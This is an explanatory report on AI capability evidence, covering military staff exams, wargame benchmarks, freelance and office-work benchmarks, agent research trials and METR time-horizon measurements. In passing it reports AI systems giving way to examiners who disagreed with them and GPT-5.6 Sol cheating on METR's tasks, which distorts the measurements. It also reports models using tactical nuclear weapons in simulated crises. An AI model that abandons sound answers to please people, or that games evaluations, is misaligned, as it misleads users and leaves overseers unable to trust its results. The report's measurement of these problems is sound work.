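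### How far to trust the marks

All eight examiners knew they were talking to AI, so the grading was not blind. They had predicted grades between B-plus and A-minus, and the actual grades were close to that, either because they had judged the systems well or because their expectations influenced their marking. One examiner gave marks that averaged in the A range but, in a survey afterwards, predicted grades from below average to failing. Boyce and colleagues suggest that future examiners mark anonymous transcripts.

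Another possible source of bias is that one examiner was apparently Nagl, an author of the study. The article thanks seven examiners by name and describes Claude naming Nagl as a key thinker on counterinsurgency "without realizing who was on the panel".

Some sessions lasted an hour, about as long as a student's exam, but others lasted only 15 minutes. The short sessions probably helped the systems, because examiners had less time to find weaknesses.

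Boyce and colleagues used an analysis of variance to check whether the differences between the systems could be due to chance. The method compares the gaps between the systems' averages with the scatter of marks within each system. The calculation depends on the *degrees of freedom*, which here should equal the number of marks minus the number of systems:

57 − 4 = 53

The article gives 54 marks, but an endnote refers to 58, so either the table omits some or the analysis includes too many. The discrepancy hardly matters, because repeating the calculation from the published averages gives much the same result.

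A more serious problem is that the method assumes the marks are independent. Three marks from one examiner for the same performance tend to move together, and the other examiners on the panel heard the same answers. As with the panel of AI markers, correlated results provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the marks came in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.7 within each group, the 57 marks would provide about as much evidence as 24 independent ones. The real number may be lower still, because each system faced only three panels.

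A cruder check treats each panel as a single result. Claude came first with all three. If the four systems were equally good and the order were random, the chance that the same system would come first every time is:

4 × (1/4)³ = 1/16

The crude check gives a probability of about 6%, whereas the published analysis puts the chance of such differences at less than 0.1%. The crude check ignores the size of Claude's lead, which makes luck less likely. Claude was probably the best of the four on this exam, but three panels are too few to establish that as firmly as the published figure implies.

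### Giving way and getting worse

All four systems showed the same weakness in the follow-up questions. They gave way when an examiner disagreed with them. Grok agreed at once when told that its answers were becoming too operational, and offered to "pull back from the tactical layer". When an examiner challenged Claude on a planning error, it replied, "Of course. You're right."

If the error was real, Claude was right to admit it. Students sometimes give way under pressure too, as Boyce and colleagues point out. To distinguish good sense from a habit of agreeing, the examiners would have to challenge correct answers as well as wrong ones and work out:

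P(gives way when wrong) − P(gives way when right)

A system that always or never gives way scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. MilBench didn't measure this. It would be well worth measuring before anyone relied on a system for planning, because a staff officer who abandons a sound plan whenever a general disapproves isn't much help.

All four systems also got worse as the sessions went on. Gemini's first answers were good, but by the third question it was repeating itself, and several examiners compared it to a tired student. After about 20 minutes, Grok's answers had become terse lists. The voice software may have caused some of this, since Gemini's voice became garbled after 10 to 15 minutes. Examiners could avoid that distraction by reading a transcript, but then they couldn't ask their own questions.

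### Two wargames with an older system

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, reached a much harsher verdict based on two exercises at the War College in July 2025. Both exercises used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o. Metcalf was later one of the MilBench examiners.

In one exercise, a team of staff officers asked Donovan for help with the early stages of a plan. Its proposal looked reasonable but ignored the limits on the team's resources. The team noticed the problem about half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay". According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

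In the other, student strategists had to recommend a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the officer running the exercise thought they should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf took this as evidence that language models can't reason *abductively*, by which they mean drawing inferences about problems that have no precedent. (Philosophers usually use the word more broadly, for inferring the best explanation of something, such as concluding from a wet street that it has rained.) They argue that a model learns patterns from existing text, but war keeps producing situations that no existing text describes, so the model has no relevant patterns to use when it matters most.

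The Taiwan exercise is poor evidence that AI can't reason about the unprecedented. The students left out Taiwan too, and that doesn't show that people can't. The officer in charge said that he had seen other students make the same omission since Taiwan dropped out of the news. People have also written about a possible Taiwan crisis for decades, so GPT-4o's training data must have included many discussions of it. Donovan more likely left Taiwan out because nothing in the exercise prompted it to mention the subject. Failing to raise a relevant risk unprompted is still a fault in a planning assistant, but it's different from being unable to reason about new situations.

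The exercise also had no control group. A fairer one would give the same crisis to perhaps twenty teams, let half of them use the system, and count how many in each half thought of Taiwan. If the counts were about equal, the system had neither helped nor hindered. To test reasoning about the unprecedented, the organisers would also need to invent a situation that wasn't in the training data.

Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that their evidence, which comes from two exercises with one old model, is "anecdotal and experiential". It is too limited to demonstrate that commercial AI fails at abductive reasoning, although Boyce and colleagues cite it as doing so.

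The ignored resource limits are better evidence of a real weakness, because a plan that needs more resources than its side has is a bad plan. But this evidence comes from one plan in one game. Ohlund said tools in DASH-3 accounted for fuel and time, so not all planning software has this fault. Donovan's mistake also did more harm because an officer trusted the machine after the team had found the error, and a more accurate model might make such trust more common.

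### Wargame benchmarks

A benchmark can be run far more often than a War College exercise. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,208 questions built from a Chinese wargaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded games. It compares language models with about 150 people, who ranged from beginners to national-level players and military instructors. The table gives scores out of 100. A different model did best in each part.

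| Part of the benchmark | Least skilled human group | Best human group | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the situation on the map | 79.9 (one group only) | 79.9 | 58.2 |
| Understanding the opponent | 77.9 | 85.7 | 49.1 |
| Choosing a plan | 45.0 | 92.3 | 60.0 |

Compared with people, the models did worst at understanding the opponent. In one task, models and people read a description of an opponent's attitude to risk and predicted the opponent's likely move. When the opponent liked taking risks, the best model scored 35.2, while even the ordinary players scored 80. The best model was better than the ordinary players at choosing a plan, but far worse than the experts.

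An AI judge, a Qwen model, marked the plans. A Qwen model was also among those tested, but it came behind GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. Yin and colleagues report that models were right 60 to 70% of the time on sequences of 50 to 100 moves, but only 35 to 40% of the time on complete campaigns of more than 150 moves. Each campaign was one long game on a map of hexagons, with no government to decide what the war was for. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

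For the newer benchmark, *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026. They wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. For very large wars, they used only one engagement with a fixed place and time, to test tactical decisions rather than the conduct of a whole war. From the Chinese Civil War, for example, they took only the Handan Campaign of 1945.

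A rubric awards up to three points each for choosing targets and allocating forces, and up to two each for timing and for protecting one's own side. Dividing the total by ten gives a score between 0 and 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.84, with 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities.

Li and colleagues then made the scenarios less clear, as intelligence would be in a real war. Claude's score fell to 0.74 when they deleted 40% of the sentences and to 0.52 when they deleted 60%. False reports lowered the score more than missing ones did, to 0.48 when contradictory reports replaced 40% of the information. The models tended to believe one report and ignore the rest, or to rely on a simple factor such as which side had more troops.

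Li and colleagues call this a collapse and conclude that current models are not ready to make such decisions alone. The conclusion is sensible, but the benchmark doesn't show that people would do better. No officers attempted the same scenarios, and an officer who lost 60% of the briefing would also plan badly. Another weakness is that all three AI judges, including Claude, were among the models being tested. Li and colleagues did compare AI judges with human experts on 27 scenarios. The AI judges agreed with the experts 89% of the time when given the experts' checklist, and only 71% without it, but they were judging whether a plan broke the laws of war, not whether it was a good plan.

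Each *WARBENCH* answer is also a single response to a fixed description. The enemy in the scenario never reacts to the model's decision, so a plan that would fail on the second day can still get full marks.

### Has an AI plan faced a live opponent?

A few projects include an opponent that reacts, though it is usually a machine. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which language models write operational plans and a simulated enemy tries to counter them in real time. This is a tougher test than scoring against a rubric, because a plan can lose. But it only shows how a plan does against that simulated enemy, which may overlook an obvious tactic or fall for a trick that would fool no human commander.

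Yin and colleagues also had a language model play whole wargames. The model set objectives, and fixed rules turned them into moves. It won about 41% of games against the platform's demonstration programs across 16 scenarios. Its win rate depended heavily on which side it played, at 63% against one side's program and 19% against the other's.

Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, comes closer to a campaign because alliances matter and a game can last for many turns. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports a benchmark in which selected models played France in 20 games each against identically configured opponents. The score is:

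score = years survived + supply centres held + (if the model wins) years left on the clock

In a game with a limit of 20 years, a model that lost everything in year 6 would score 6. A model that survived to the end with ten supply centres would score 30, and one that won in year 12 with 18 centres would score 20 + 18 + 8 = 46. Anybody can check these scores without judging how well a plan was written. However, Diplomacy leaves out most of what makes a real campaign difficult to supply and coordinate, and its rules define winning for every player.

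The aim a model is given can change whether it uses nuclear weapons. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses experiments in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play nuclear crises against one another in 21 match-ups. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. But War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a similar game in which two AI-run states kept finding ways to avoid war over a border dispute. They used nuclear weapons only after the organisers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The organisers ran each version only a few times and don't claim to know why their results differed from Payne's. Panda and Reddie add that games between language models are evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. A campaign plan that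 has beaten only other models is therefore untested against a human enemy.

None of these studies had an AI write a complete campaign plan and then put it into effect against live human opponents. Such a test would be expensive. If AI plans really won 60% of their games and human plans won 40%, researchers would need about 95 games with each kind of plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a serious wargame can occupy a roomful of officers for days. They would need more games if the umpires were as inconsistent as the AI judges that were given wide discretion in Epstein's experiment.

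Live opponents seem to be becoming more common. In October 2026, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) listed a Marine Corps tournament that set people against AI among its top stories. A tournament can provide human opponents and repeated games. But a player who moves one turn at a time can correct a mistake on the next, while a campaign plan commits troops and supplies weeks before anyone knows what the enemy will do. To test a plan, the organisers would have to collect it before the first move and record how much of it survived the game.

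## Which open-ended tasks do the strongest systems still fail?

Few people have tested AI on whole campaign plans, but there is better evidence about other long, open-ended work. In the second half of 2026, the strongest AI systems still failed most whole freelance projects and most long office tasks on a computer. Experts also rejected two AI attempts at original research. The systems did far better at short professional documents. There is no accepted test for writing books, so it is unclear how well they do it.

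### Short professional documents

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built to measure how well AI does paid office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. In an example from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices.

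For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The files weren't labelled by author, but the grading wasn't perfectly blind because the models had recognisable styles and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work.

The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work was at least as good as the expert's. In the original tests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

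A human expert would lose some comparisons too, so the remaining 26% are not failures in the way that a failed exam is. If two equally good experts tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% and score 57%, counting ties. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that. But the score treats all losses the same, whether a quote was merely ugly or had a wrong price that could lose the client.

GDPval also doesn't test whether a model can work out what the job is, which is a difficult part of office work. Each task supplies all the necessary information and requires one finished answer, and the model can't ask a colleague questions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context.

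It's hard to say how much the scores have risen since February. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published with its new flagship model in September 2026, don't include GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, tested Astra on its own adaptation of GDPval and found it about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead of 45 points means winning about 56% of comparisons, so Sol's advantage was small. Scores on adapted benchmarks can also differ greatly from scores on the originals. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra, but Artificial Analysis reports 69% on its own version.

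In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that AI's abilities at text-based job tasks mostly rose gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. They used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks.

### Whole freelance projects

Scores are much lower on the *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of 240 complete projects such as product designs, animated advertisements and floor plans. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) obtained most of the projects by paying freelancers for samples of past work. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

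Three people, who know which work is the professional's, decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. Manus, the best system at the launch in October 2025, passed on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of the 240.

By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, or about 38 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 achieved this score, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give the top score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Given the sampling error with 240 projects, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. These results came out before GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what AI could do by the end of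 the year.

Some of the improvement came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham say the first tests gave systems only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July the systems had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI criticised each piece of work before submission. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50. These changes don't explain all of the improvement, because Opus 4.5 had scored only 4% even with more time and software.

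Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this isn't strong evidence of reliable grading because nearly all the work failed. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The careless exam markers described earlier agreed so often for the same reason. The researchers did recheck every success, and they expected agreement to fall as the AI's work improved and the decisions became harder.

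### Why the two benchmarks differ so much

The same model can do very well on GDPval and very badly on the Remote Labor Index. The table compares the two benchmarks using GPT-5.2, which has a published score on both.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Mostly real past projects |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
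| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Do graders know which work is human? | Not officially | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| Best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

The difference in length between a 29-hour project and a seven-hour task probably explains less of the gap than the kind of work does. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Systems failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes. Language models learn mainly from text, and most GDPval tasks ask for text or office files.

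A whole project also gives the AI more ways to fail. One brief asked for a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A client would probably reject the job if the floor plan was excellent but the bathroom design was unusable. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

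That picture also shows why AI judges struggle with this benchmark. A judge has to open the 3D model and inspect it to notice the problem. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it passed the same overall share of older AI models' projects as human graders did. The judge then passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people passed 8.3%.

Mazeika and colleagues' index excludes work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could replace freelancers.

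### Original research

Many forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that AI will soon do AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The people who wrote each paper then graded the agent's version. Because neither paper was public, the agent couldn't have found the answers online or learned them in training.

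One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from a tabular-data model's training data. The agents aimed to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. They had six days, $3,000 of model use, powerful processors for experiments and full web access.

Both failed. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1.

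The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, but otherwise the agents solved their own technical problems. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the eleven had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

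The research itself was much weaker. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals that might reveal unusual data and, when they didn't work, concluded that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal at all. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and after working on the same questions for months, they may have preferred their own approaches. The rejections still seem fair. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The agents had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it made many of the same criticisms as the human graders.

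Two questions are a very small sample. The researchers repeated one with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and got similar results. They have not yet published tests of newer models.

AI has had research papers accepted before. A system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a major language-research conference, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers. These acceptances show that AI can sometimes produce a publishable paper, but they don't show how often. Suppose a weak paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance. The chance that at least one of ten such papers gets in is:

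1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A developer who submitted all ten could announce the success without mentioning the rejections. Conference reviewing is also quite random. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again.

OpenAI's figures suggest that agents need help even with shorter research tasks. In September 2026 the company said that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help.

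Mathematics is an important exception. OpenAI says Astra has helped solve longstanding open problems, and the company published two of the model's results on gaps between prime numbers. Other mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but deciding whether an AI experiment was worth doing takes more judgment.

### Long tasks on a computer

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of 108 tasks for AI to complete on a simulated desktop, using programs and websites as an office worker would. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Two people independently completed each task to confirm that it was possible, but this doesn't show how often an ordinary office worker would succeed.

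In one task, the AI has to submit an expenses claim. It reads the company's guide, finds the right amounts on receipts, matches them to bank records and fills in an old-fashioned web form. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should include. If the evidence conflicts, the AI should ask the user before submitting anything.

Each task in the benchmark has about 27 checkpoints, and the benchmark reports two scores. *Full completion* is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, while the *partial score* gives credit for each checkpoint. An expenses claim with 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints right would get a partial score of 96% but count as zero for full completion. Programs check most of the results, and an AI judge awards 11.5% of the marks.

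At launch in June 2026, the best system was Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%. Together these figures show how close it came on the tasks it didn't finish. Finished tasks have a partial score of 100%, so the average for the others was:

(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%

On average, Opus got less than halfway through the tasks it failed, so many of those failures can't have been near misses. Each attempt cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed task.

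Results have improved since. The table gives full-completion scores as of late November 2026 from Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI agents' results. Snorkel AI and Simular, which ran some of the tests, helped create the benchmark.

| System | Tasks completed in full | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Sai | 28.3% | Simular, its developer |
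| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | Meta, its developer |

An August revision changed some of the benchmark's tasks and its grading, so the rise from 20.6% to 32.0% isn't an exact measure of progress. The table leaves out the 41.7% Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.1 because Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading. OpenAI's published figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on only the tasks that work without internet access, so it can't be compared with any number in the table.

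Unlike the freelance projects, these tasks became harder for AI as they got longer. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models in that comparison completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

### Books and the Marcus–Brundage bet

A book is longer than almost anything in these benchmarks and much harder to grade. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write a bestseller by about 2032, but they had not agreed on how to recognise success.

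In a fair test of novels, readers would judge books by AI and by professional writers without knowing which were which. A novel of 90,000 words takes about six hours to read at 250 words a minute. If five people read each of 20 AI novels and 20 human ones, the test would need 200 readings, or about 1,200 hours. Short extracts would take much less time, but they would mainly test style. Readers can't tell from an extract whether the ending follows from the beginning, and a machine can keep up a style without keeping track of an argument or a plot, as GPT-2's essay on the Civil War showed.

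The organisers would also need a record of how each book was made. If an editor chose the best of 50 drafts and corrected the plot, readers would be judging the editor's work as well as the machine's.

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is sceptical of current AI, made a bet at odds of 10:1 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) lists the tasks, which include writing books of Pulitzer Prize quality, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, each with little or no human help.

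These three tasks could decide the bet, because an AI that fails all of them can complete at most seven of the ten. One reader of Marcus and Brundage's post objected that hardly any people could do them either. The objection is fair if the bet is about matching an average person. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but that forecast is too old to be a good guide to his chances now.

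Three of the other tasks need specialist skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases, reliably producing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines, and translating any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra quotes a legal software company that praises the model for spotting unsupported assumptions, but this doesn't measure how often it invents cases. The announcement also gives Astra's score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, as 74.1%. DeepSWE differs from the task in the bet, but a system that fails about a quarter of the benchmark's problems probably can't reliably produce long programs without bugs.

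The proof task may be closer to being solved. In early 2025 the Metaculus forecasters gave a 90% chance that it would be done before 2030. Astra has since scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, though solving problems is different from translating other people's proofs.

The last four tasks are to follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies without making things up, and learn a new video game quickly. Astra found every requested passage in texts longer than most novels. That ability helps with the novel task, but finding passages doesn't show whether Astra understands, for example, why a character lied. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, using OpenAI's own settings. This is good evidence for the game task, although the Center for AI Safety listed testing a real-time game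 among the jobs AI still couldn't do in July.

A single good biography or legal brief would prove little, because the bet requires work people can depend on. The table shows what is still missing for each task, using the three senses of "unsolved": no success at all, no reliable success, or no accepted test.

| Task | What is missing | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short professional documents | Reliability | AI won or tied 74% of comparisons, February 2026 |
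| Whole freelance projects | Reliability | 15.8% accepted, July 2026 |
| Original AI research | Reliability | Two papers rejected in 2026; a few accepted in 2025 |
| Computer tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours | Reliability | 32.0% completed in full, November 2026 |
| Computer tasks of more than 163 minutes | Any success | None completed, June 2026 |
| Legal briefs without invented cases | Reliability | A customer's praise, September 2026 |
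| Long programs without bugs | Reliability | 74.1% on a different coding test, September 2026 |
| Translating any proof for a computer to check | Reliability | 97.6% on a different mathematics test, September 2026 |
| Understanding new films and novels; accurate short biographies | Reliability | Perfect retrieval from long texts, September 2026 |
| Learning new video games | Reliability | 99.9% on puzzle games, September 2026 |
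| Prize-quality books and screenplays | An accepted test | No agreed standard |
| Nobel-quality discoveries | An accepted test | No agreed standard |

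## Why do systems pass exams and fail at longer work?

An exam question takes a student minutes, while a freelance project can take a professional several days. A longer job offers more chances to go wrong, but that can't fully explain AI's failures, because systems did no worse on the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index than on the shorter ones. Other probable causes are the way companies train models, the models' limited memory, and their lack of access to information that nobody has written down. Exam scores may also have overstated the systems' ability.

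### Small errors add up

Suppose a job has n steps and a system gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the job, then:

P(success) = pⁿ

When the steps of a job are linked, one mistake is enough to fail the whole job. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 67% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, but only a 13% chance of completing 100. Exams don't expose this weakness because each question starts afresh, so a system with the same accuracy would still score about 98%.

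The formula predicts that small gains in accuracy will matter a great deal on long jobs. Raising p from 98% to 99% would hardly change an exam score, but it would raise the chance of finishing 100 steps from 13% to 37%. Learning to recover from mistakes also helps. If the original system repaired four out of five of its errors, its effective error rate would fall from 2% to 0.4%, and it would finish 100 steps 67% of the time, which is how often it finished 20 steps without repairs.

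The computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 allow a rough test. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them, and each task had about 27 checkpoints. The formula implies a pass rate of about 94.3% per checkpoint, since 0.943²⁷ ≈ 0.21. At that rate, its partial score would have been about 94% if an error at one checkpoint did not affect the others, and about 49% if the first error ended all progress. The actual score was 54.8%, much closer to the second case. However, some tasks may have been beyond Opus from the start, which would also lower the partial score.

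### METR's time horizons

The best data on how success varies with task length come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI. It measures a system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, with length counted as the time a skilled person needs. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, which AI agents usually finish several times faster.

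METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do most of its tasks against the clock. It then has each model attempt every task several times and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler rule. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the formula for linked steps with minutes in place of steps, and it makes the 50% horizon a half-life, like that of a radioactive element:

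P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Under Ord's rule, a model's 80% horizon should be about 0.32 of its 50% horizon. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, so the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon. The model was much less reliable on short tasks than the rule predicted from its 50% horizon.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a rule that lets the failure rate change:

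P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate starts high and falls. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. In response, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He estimates that k is about 0.6 for most models and about 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is closer but still too long. Ord says he is puzzled by the model's results.

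Hamilton takes the falling rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. METR's data can't show this directly, because they come from separate tasks of different lengths, not from tracking one attempt from start to finish. Two tasks that take a person the same time may also differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

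A mixture of that kind can produce a falling failure rate by itself. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, with a half-life of 20 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is just under two hours and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Most of its failures on short tasks come from the group with the 30-minute half-life, and nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the other group.

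METR's fitting method probably widens the gap too. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. In March 2026, METR (2026) measured the effect by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine.

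The table shows how the ratio has changed in newer Claude models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at most 0.25 |

The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 follows from METR's March analysis. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the figure for Mythos Preview off METR's chart. All three ratios are below the 0.32 that a constant failure rate predicts.

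The rows aren't strictly comparable. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimates are also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with that task set.

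Cheating has made time horizons even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

In November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year. Faisal's figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

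### Training favours what can be checked

The tasks behind these horizons have something in common with exam questions, which is that a program can check most of the answers. So can the companies that train the models, and they use such checks in *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. In a common version, attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its influence on training depends on how it compares with the average:

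Aᵢ = rᵢ − average reward

If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. The right attempts get +0.75, which makes them more likely in future, and the wrong ones get −0.25. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of any success in eight attempts, so it learns slowly from hard tasks. Long tasks are also difficult to learn from because a single mark after 20 hours of work doesn't show which decision was the mistake.

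The method can work very well on short problems. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had raised a model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to over 70%.

If training of this kind explains the pattern of successes and failures, AI should improve fastest at coding and mathematics and lag where success is hard to define or slow to appear. METR's November update supports this prediction. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation result would be stronger evidence with a human comparison, since METR's staff design evaluations for a living and would probably reject many proposals from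 people too.

In earlier work, METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to accept.

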